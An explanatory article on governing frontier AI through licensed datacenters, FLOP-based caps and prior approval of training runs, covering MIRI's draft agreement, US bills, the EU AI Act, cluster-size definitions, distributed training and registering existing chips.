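# Licensed datacenters and prior approval for frontier AI training runs

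## Chips, training runs and the basic proposal

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would control the hardware used to build it. Large groups of AI chips could be housed only in licensed facilities, meaning registered datacenters whose operators accept monitoring. Developers would also need permission from a public authority before starting a large training run. These proposals appear in draft treaties, research reports and, more loosely, bills in the US Congress. No country has such a regime in force. Most supporters worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work and that people might be unable to control. They want a way to stop anyone from building it too soon.

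### Chips, datacenters and rented computing

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a recipe for combining them with an input such as a question. Producing even a short answer can take trillions of multiplications and additions. AI chips suit this work because they do many of these operations at once. NVIDIA's graphics processing units and Google's tensor processing units are the best known. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and people drafting rules count other chips in H100-equivalents.

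One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies install thousands of them in a datacenter, a building with the power supply, cooling and fast network links that let the chips work on a single job. The company that runs the datacenter (the operator) is often not the one that trains the model (the developer). Some developers own their datacenters, while others rent chips through cloud services from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google and choose what software to run. Rental complicates any rule about training, because an operator may know who is paying for the chips without knowing what that customer is computing.

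Customers use the chips for training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters. The developer passes huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats, often for months. Later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and scores guide the adjustments) change the parameters again. Inference means running the finished model for its users, with the parameters fixed.

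The same chips can train new AI models and run existing ones. Confiscating them would stop training, but it would also shut down the chatbots and coding tools people already rely on. The treaty drafts are meant to avoid this, so enforcing them requires knowing what chips are doing as well as where they are.

### FLOP and FLOP per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of chips. They differ as kilometres driven differ from kilometres per hour. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the total as a rough indicator of what a model may be able to do, and the speed as an indicator of whether a group of chips could handle large-scale training at all. (They abbreviate the speed as FLOPS,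 as many writers do, which looks unhelpfully like the plural of FLOP.)

A short formula connects the two:

> training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Take 10,000 H100s and round their peak speed up to 10^15 FLOP per second each. Suppose they achieve half of that and run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

> 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP

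The share of peak speed that chips reach is uncertain because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and how long they wait depends on the model, the network and the engineers' skill. Half is a reasonable round figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assume the same share when they estimate what training runs cost in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

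The number format also matters, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A developer might try to lower its official total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would prevent this by requiring the developer to count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

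### Two limits

The simplest form of the proposal limits where chips may be and what each training run may use.

The location limit applies to covered clusters, which are connected groups of chips above a set size (more than 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty draft). These may operate only in facilities that the supervising authority knows about and can inspect. The run limit is a per-run cap on training FLOP, with a band below it where runs need prior approval. Scher and colleagues put the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could train below 10^22 without telling anyone.

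If a government adopted only the location limit, it would license datacenters without knowing what training runs took place inside them. It could register every large datacenter, count the chips and post inspectors at the gates. The operator of the 10,000 H100s in the example could still use them to answer customers' questions on Monday, begin a training run on Tuesday morning and pass 10^24 FLOP on Thursday, without moving any chip from its registered location.

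A government with only the run limit has the opposite problem, because it cannot measure runs on chips it doesn't know about. Honest developers would report their runs and stay under the cap, but a developer with something to hide would use undeclared chips.

Besides closing each other's gaps, the limits let an inspector use the formula to calculate, from the number and type of chips in a building, the most computation anyone could have done there since the last inspection. Even at full peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a hundred need almost four months. The calculation doesn't depend on the operator's claims, but it does require a complete inventory of the chips.

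A complete count of chips is more feasible than it sounds, at least for large stocks. According to the treaty draft's commentary, 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the 10,000 in the example would have cost roughly $300 million, excluding the building and electricity. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the chips being expensive and specialized, and on frontier training needing thousands of them. Under their plan, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and then monitor their use.

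Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to taxation. A legislature defines what people owe, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for cheats. Prior approval of training runs corresponds to withholding because it blocks a violation in advance, whereas a fine comes after the model exists.

### Why count computation at all

FLOP is a rough proxy for danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues still reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Prior approval also can't depend on such tests, because there is no model to test before the run. But the developer knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long, so an authority can estimate the run's FLOP in advance.

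A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They therefore propose setting the cap low and restricting research into better training methods. Their proposed agreement would prohibit new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

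I read 10^24 as a cautious guess, not a measured boundary between safe and unsafe models. The case for it depends on how bad one thinks guessing too high would be.

### The four main documents

The treaty draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. The draft has no official standing. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers, describe many of the numbers as guesses and expect real negotiators to rewrite the text. Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the longer agreement in November 2025. It has the same two central limits but a different governing body. Its council starts with the United States and China, while the treaty draft gives 15 states seats on an executive council. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for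 their agreement does not yet exist.

The two American bills are further from the basic proposal. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024. It would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to oversee large datacenters, AI chips, cloud providers and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That office would have reviewed models after training but before deployment. The bill went to committee and lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later; FYI's bill tracker, under *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists its introduction as the only action. S. 2938, a separate Senate bill of September 2025, uses the same 10^26 figure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It gives the Secretary of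 Energy a role in revising the definition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would also submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is closer to prior approval than S. 5616 was, but the permission covers the company and the release, and Sanders and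 Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no rule about where chips may be located.

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

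### Compute thresholds in existing law

Governments have already written FLOP thresholds into law, though for milder purposes than prior approval. The first prominent one was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including planned training runs, but they did not need approval to proceed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

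The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can update the threshold without full parliamentary approval, which helps keep it from becoming outdated.

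California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill, developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each released model. Smaller developers need only provide a high-level report, and the state sets no standard that the framework must meet. These duties began on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's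 under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The last column of the table applies the formula to the same 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed.

| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | 10^26 | Report to the government | 231 days |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk and security duties | 23 days |
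| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Published reports; a risk framework for large developers | 231 days |
| S. 5616 | Lapsed | 10^26 | Federal review before deployment | 231 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | 10^25 | Pause, then a federal charter | 23 days |
| MIRI agreement | Proposal | 10^22 | Approval before the run | 33 minutes |
| MIRI agreement | Proposal | 10^24 | Prohibition | 2.3 days |

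None of the existing laws requires a developer to get approval before training. They impose duties on the developer once a model is large enough, and a developer that meets them may train as large a model as it can afford. Their thresholds are also ten to a hundred times higher than the cap above which the MIRI agreement prohibits training. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would fall below every threshold now in force but above MIRI's cap.

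Other federal efforts in 2026 focus on the weeks before release. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, invites developers to submit models for voluntary cybersecurity testing. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, but the agency could not block the release. King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Warner's bill also drops the compute threshold and covers models based on their performance on dangerous tasks. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), relies on independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports.

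## Which clusters of chips need a licensed facility

A rule that requires chips to be kept in licensed facilities needs a minimum cluster size, because inspectors could not visit every office with a few graphics cards. Drafters have to decide how many chips, connected in what way, make a covered cluster. The MIRI agreement and S. 5616, the lapsed Senate bill, set minimums that differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

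### Two definitions

Scher and colleagues cover any group of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, provided that at least one of these is true:

- the chips are in the same place;
- the links between their separate server boxes add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
- someone has networked them to work on a job together.

To compare different chips, the agreement uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure familiar from US export controls. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

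> TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that scores 7,920 counts as half an H100.

H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two servers hold exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but a third in the same building would bring them under it. A single rack of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips also falls under the definition because it holds 72.

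U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 defined a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that is about 101,000 H100s. The owner would only have had to report the facility's location and ownership. The bill did not require a licence, an inspection or a count of the chips.

S. 5616 also didn't specify a number format. H100s work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so about 50,000 would be enough if 8-bit calculations counted. Chipmakers advertise a speed twice as high again for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Three months before the bill, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under Executive Order 14110. The rule used the same 10^20 figure but specified "without sparsity", and it covered machines connected at more than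 300 Gbit/s, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and models. The order also required owners to report each cluster's total computing power, according to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), but S. 5616 did not.

### How the size limit depends on the run cap

The formula for training FLOP also works in reverse. A drafter who has a cap in mind, and a length of time that no one would want to spend training, can calculate the largest cluster that is safe to leave unlicensed:

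> number of chips = cap ÷ (speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI agreement starts to require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where it prohibits training. Both times double at 16-bit precision. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a two-year run "unprecedentedly long" and suggests that someone might detect it. The size limit therefore does little to stop unapproved runs just above 10^22 FLOP, but it makes prohibited runs impractical on any single unlicensed cluster.

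S. 5616 would have required owners to report datacenters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Running at half of peak, such a facility reaches the bill's 10^26 FLOP training threshold in about 23 days. The reporting rule would have identified the places where a developer could do such a run quickly, but a datacenter half that size could have done it in 46 days without its owner reporting anything. This mattered little in S. 5616, because the federal review before deployment applied to the model wherever the developer had trained it. If a system of prior approval licensed only facilities above 10^20 FLOP per second, it would leave a large gap, since a developer could do the same run in a smaller, unlicensed datacenter.

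The table applies MIRI's two-year standard to higher caps. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard it is to find datacenters of various sizes.

| Run cap (FLOP) | Largest unlicensed cluster (H100s) | Finding clusters of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 | Quite difficult |
| 10^25 | 160 | Between difficult and unclear |
| 10^26 | 1,600 | Unclear |
| 10^27 | 16,000 | Probably easy |

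A strict cap forces the authority to look for clusters it may be unable to find. MIRI concedes that 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

A fixed size limit also falls further below the largest datacenters as the industry grows. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI datacenter had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, three months before senators introduced S. 5616, so the bill's threshold was close to the record. By June 2025 the record was 300,000, and it has been doubling every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Amazon runs the site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and it can draw more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts.

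Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Some of the rest are in other very large datacenters, but a licensing rule that covered only very large datacenters could miss millions of chips.

### Hard cases

Another U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), measures size by electricity. Bernie Sanders introduced it in March to halt the construction and upgrading of AI datacenters. It covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that also have either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts supports roughly 14,000 chips. Officials can check a power connection more easily than the contents of thousands of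 servers. But newer chips do more work per watt, so 20 megawatts supports more computation every year. The bill therefore also covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define.

The definitions treat a small university cluster very differently. Suppose a physics department owns four eight-chip servers, worth about $1 million. Under the MIRI agreement, it would have to open its machine room to monitoring or move the servers to a larger datacenter and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because cloud customers already use chips remotely. The department could still train small models without approval, although its 32 chips can pass 10^22 FLOP in under four days. Neither S. 5616's reporting rule nor the moratorium's power test would affect the cluster.

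Shared buildings are harder to classify. Ten companies might each keep one eight-chip server in an otherwise ordinary commercial datacenter. The building would then hold 80 chips, and the MIRI definition contains no exception for separate owners. The moratorium bill avoids this problem by counting only equipment under common ownership or operation. That is fairer to the tenants, but it gives someone who wants to hide a cluster a reason to split it among several companies with concealed owners.

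Ordinary machines in the same building as AI chips don't count toward MIRI's threshold of 16, but they make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Under the agreement, governments should therefore avoid housing the two together. According to its commentary, though, separating them might cause more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

Gaming cards can train AI models too. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they include hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300 TPP, a third of an H100's score. Putting 48 of these cards in one room would just exceed the limit, so a large gaming café could qualify as a covered cluster. Negotiators would presumably exempt the café, but they would then have to justify treating the same cards differently in a warehouse. *How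 to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how to verify such agreements, does not cover consumer graphics cards and leaves for further research whether they could be used for violations.

The definitions differ on whether linked sites count as one cluster. Two rooms in different cities, each with 12 H100s, form one covered cluster under the MIRI agreement if a 100 Gbit/s line connects them. The agreement also forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to escape the definition. S. 5616 counted only machines in the same place, so two sites of 60,000 H100s each would both have fallen below its threshold, even if one company used them for a single run. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several datacenters, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

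The last hard case is a slow chip with a lot of memory. Memory holds the model during training, but H100-equivalents don't count it. Scher and colleagues knew this and chose to measure speed because they thought it mattered more overall. Slow chips with large memories therefore count for little toward their limit, even though their owner may be able to train a fairly large model on them.

### Is 16 chips too low?

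In an online discussion of the MIRI agreement, one commenter argued that its threshold of 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs had already used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. The commenter calculated that 16 H100s running at half of their 16-bit peak would take 1,981 years to do as much, far longer than any ban is likely to last. The commenter proposed a threshold of 64 H100s instead. Even if better methods cut the necessary computation tenfold, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match a leading model.

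MIRI replied that the disagreement is mainly about the cap. Its two-year standard is based on how long a cluster would take to reach its deliberately cautious cap of 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the commenter's 5 × 10^26. Someone who thinks the higher cap is safe could apply the same standard and leave clusters of up to 8,000 H100s unlicensed. The commenter's figure of 64 is much closer to MIRI's number than to 8,000.

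The tenfold allowance is the weak point in the objection. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes just over two years, and the gap between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 closes in less than six. The agreement's restrictions on research should slow this down. If they worked perfectly, the case for a limit of 64 chips would be fairly good, but a limit of 16 allows a larger margin of safety if they don't.

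MIRI also argues that the rule would barely affect hobbyists. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and home internet connections are slower than 25 Gbit/s, so friends who link their computers would not create a covered cluster by accident. This is convincing for individuals, but it doesn't address universities, hospitals and small companies. The burden would fall on them, because three servers are an ordinary purchase for such organisations.

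The treaty commentary from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledges that the limit may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. One eight-chip server would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but to enforce that limit, inspectors would have to look for every pair of servers.

### Training across many small sites

A size limit works best if large training runs need many chips in one place or connected by very fast links. That used to be a safe assumption. To divide a run among groups of chips, developers commonly give each group a copy of the model and different data to train on, then combine the copies' updates after every step, which requires sending enormous amounts of data between the groups. In low-communication training, each copy takes many steps before the groups combine their results.

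Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often reduce synchronization by as much as a factor of 500. That would lower a requirement of 25 Gbit/s to 50 Mbit/s, which many home connections can carry. Link speed would then no longer show whether the chips at either end could train a model together.

MIRI's definition still covers sites with slow connections between them if someone has networked them to work on one job. But an inspector can apply that condition only after learning what the chips are doing, and nobody has to register or monitor a site with 16 chips or fewer. The authority would therefore have no good way to notice an illegal network of such sites. Similar methods could help a customer split a run among cloud providers.

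How well this works at large scale is less certain. By mid-2025, startups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Those models scored worse than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues note that the startups were mostly trying to show that such training was possible, and they expect improvement. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from modelling at MIRI that clusters under the 16-chip limit could together exceed the agreement's cap, and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

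Low-communication training doesn't reduce the total computation a model needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect the quantity of chips, and measures such as export controls, to remain important. A developer who spreads a run over many small sites still has to obtain all the chips, and an authority with good sales records might notice the purchases even if it never found the sites.

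## Moving existing chips into licensed facilities

Sales records help less with chips that changed hands before any authority was tracking them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A licensing regime that covered only new chips would exclude all of that capacity. Article V of the MIRI agreement therefore covers existing chips too.

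### Article V, step by step

Under Article V, each government has 120 days to locate and inventory the covered clusters on its territory (those above the 16-chip limit). These clusters may then operate only in facilities the government has declared to the supervising authority. The government must also file a register of the chips with their serial numbers and update it every 90 days. The authority must receive 14 days' notice before anyone transfers chips. A broken chip counts as working until the authority certifies its destruction.

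Suppose a group of hospitals keeps three eight-chip servers in a basement. Officials find them through a supplier's invoices and enter the 24 chips' serial numbers in the register. The hospitals rent space in a licensed facility. The authority receives the required two weeks' notice of the move, and an inspector can check that the same 24 chips left the basement and arrived at the facility. After the move, the hospitals' staff use the servers over the network.

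Inspectors need serial numbers because a count alone is easy to falsify. An inspector who sees 5,000 chips in one city on Monday and 5,000 in another on Friday may have seen the same chips twice. Serial numbers also let the authority compare the register with manufacturers' records and ask what happened to any chip missing from the register.

The rule on broken chips closes a similar gap. Without it, the operator of a 10,000-chip site could write off 500 working chips as faulty and secretly sell them or install them elsewhere. At half their peak speed, 500 H100s would reach the agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 46 days.

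None of this needs new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start immediately by visiting datacenters, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The obstacle is getting governments to let inspectors in.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

Only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, according to Epoch AI. The range depends on whether installation takes one quarter or two. A register compiled only from working datacenters would miss the other 4 to 8 million, which were in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished datacenters.

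The stock tripled during 2025 and has kept growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. About 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have followed that trend since, the total will be about 49 million by the end of 2026. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total would be 52 million by the end of 2026.

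The true figure may be higher. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large datacenters, some still under construction, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents and 27% of deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million as early as July, although counting unfinished sites may inflate it.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the capacity shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

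A government could therefore fill most of the American part of a register by writing to five companies. About a quarter of the world's chips belong to neither those five nor the Chinese companies. The owners of these chips include specialist cloud providers, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and smaller owners whom Epoch AI does not itemize. Together they held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a search for hidden or forgotten chips would concentrate on them.

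OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the register would list the chips they train on under the names of owners such as Microsoft and Amazon.

These estimates are too rough to audit a register. Epoch AI builds them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction. Governments could fail to declare five million H100-equivalents and the world total would still look plausible. Factory records would be much better evidence. A single company in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so an authority with access to its production records could start from a nearly complete count. The chips are harder to track after they leave the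 factory, because chip designers often sell them to server assemblers, who sell the finished machines to someone else.

### Will new chips swamp the old ones?

Finding old chips is expensive and intrusive, and Scher and colleagues consider the objection that it may also be pointless. If the total number of chips multiplies every year, those sold before the agreement will soon be a small part of it. An authority could therefore register new chips as they leave the factory and wait for the old ones to become irrelevant.

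The growth figures support the first half of this claim. The table is based on the assumptions that an agreement starts at the end of 2026, the authority tracks every later chip, quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold per year, and 1% of the old stock escapes registration.

| End of year | Total sold (million H100-equivalents) | Old chips' share of total | Unregistered chips (million) | Their share of total |
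|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 49 | 100% | 0.49 | 1% |
| 2027 | 122 | 40% | 0.49 | 0.4% |
| 2028 | 306 | 16% | 0.49 | 0.16% |

Within two years, old chips fall to about a sixth of the total and the unregistered ones to almost none of it, but 490,000 unregistered chips remain. Together, at half their peak speed, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 70 minutes and match the largest training runs so far, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 24 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock.

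The reply is right if the cap stays fixed, because a secret developer then needs only enough chips to exceed it, regardless of how many chips other datacenters have. The objection would be stronger under a regime that let licensed developers train ever larger models and aimed only to stop others from catching up, because half a million ageing chips would fall further behind each year.

The authority should care most about how many unregistered chips one person or government could bring together, rather than the absolute number. If 490,000 unregistered chips sit in groups of ten or twenty with owners who don't know one another, nobody can use them for a single run. A single owner with 5,000 chips is more dangerous, since those chips could pass the cap in under five days.

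Old chips will also wear out, but slowly. Epoch AI expects AI hardware to last several years and thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Better training methods also make the surviving chips more useful. If those methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden stock that lost a fifth of its chips each year would still more than double its effective capacity each year, unless the agreement's limits on research slowed that improvement.

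Waiting for safer hardware has the same problem. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. For those five and a half to eight years, most enforcement would have to work on chips without such meters. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on for existing chips in less than two years. But someone would have to fit it to the chips, so the authority would still need to know where they are. A software update sent over the internet wouldn't be enough, because an owner with something to hide could decline to install it.

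### Forms of grandfathering

Grandfathering means letting something continue on easier terms after a new rule takes effect. People use the word for several arrangements that would leave very different numbers of chips uncontrolled.

The mildest option is to license a large datacenter where it stands. The chips stay in the building, the company still owns them, and monitors work on site. MIRI's draft would apply this to most of the world's capacity. It disrupts little, but it preserves a working AI datacenter that the host state could seize if it decided to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues write that if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas a state that keeps its chips could break out quickly. They accept this risk so that existing AI models can stay in use.

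Small clusters cost too much to inspect one by one, so their owners would move the hardware to a larger licensed site and use it remotely. This would take the chips out of private premises, but the authority would still have to find out what the owners run on them. The licensed sites would also need spare space, power and cooling, and providing these could take longer than finding the chips.

A government could instead buy the chips. MIRI's figures imply a 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, so 200,000 of them would cost around $6 billion. At that price, all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost some $600 billion, though newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. A voluntary purchase mainly attracts owners who have no better use for their chips. Someone planning a secret training run would keep theirs, and sellers might spend the money on newer hardware.

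A deadline, such as Article V's 120 days, gives honest owners time to comply. After it passes, an undeclared cluster is a violation regardless of how it was used. Until then, owners can keep using their chips, and 10,000 H100s running at half speed for 120 days can perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or fifty times the cap. The ban on large runs would therefore have to apply from the first day, before inspectors could check most of the sites.

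Permanently exempting existing chips is the most generous option and the hardest to defend under a low cap. US law takes a somewhat similar approach to machine guns, letting civilians own and trade those registered before May 1986 but not newer ones. Because the supply is fixed, the old guns now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Exempt chips would probably sell at a premium too, and the highest bidders would include people who wanted to train without permission. Registration would at least show where the chips went. Without it, an exemption would leave the whole existing stock, around 50 million H100-equivalents, available for unapproved runs.

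### What the US Constitution requires

Most of these chips are private property in the United States. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. An owner who wins a claim under the clause usually gets money, so the clause affects the cost of moving chips more than whether the government may move them.

A compulsory purchase of chips clearly falls under the Takings Clause. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause protects movable goods as well as land, holding that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. The government would likewise have to pay roughly market value for any chips it seized.

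Licensing a datacenter in place carries much less risk. The owner keeps the chips and can still earn money from them, and courts generally judge such restrictions by the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's investment expectations and the character of the government's action. A company that bought chips to train very large models could argue that a cap on training destroyed the purpose of its investment. The government would answer that the same chips can run existing models for paying customers. It could also cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where the Supreme Court remarked that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

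Requiring datacenters to admit inspectors raises a separate takings question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. But it said that health and safety inspections, including those a business accepts as a condition of a permit, will generally not be takings. Inspections required by a datacenter licence would fit that exception fairly well if they were related to the licence's purpose.

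Forced relocation is the least certain case. The rule looks like regulation because the hospitals would still own their servers and be able to use them. But they would lose physical possession, which makes it look more like the taking of the raisins. Congress could avoid years of litigation by paying for transport and hosting, which for small clusters would cost far less than buying the chips.

### Finding the chips in time

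MIRI's researchers rate clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents as easy to find and those below 100 as quite difficult, based on their judgement rather than a trial search. They expect the largest sites to stand out because of their size and electricity use, and because many are publicly known.

Public evidence is enough to locate the largest sites. Liang describes 60 or so, averaging about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, and Epoch AI tracks them without any power to demand records. But these sites hold only about a quarter of deployed capacity. Owners, suppliers and power companies presumably know where most of the rest is, though a government would have to compel them to disclose it.

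Under MIRI's draft, owners of smaller sites would have to report, and officials would check sales records, interview people who build datacenters and send police after suspected smugglers. Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking the chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because a developer could split a run among several smaller sites. They suggest that sites with 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

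The timetable could also be staged, starting with large sites because they are easier to find. Governments would have ten days to declare and centralize datacenters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then 30 days for those above 10,000, with smaller sites following. Inspectors could begin with the sites that hold most of the computing power instead of covering every server room in the country at once.

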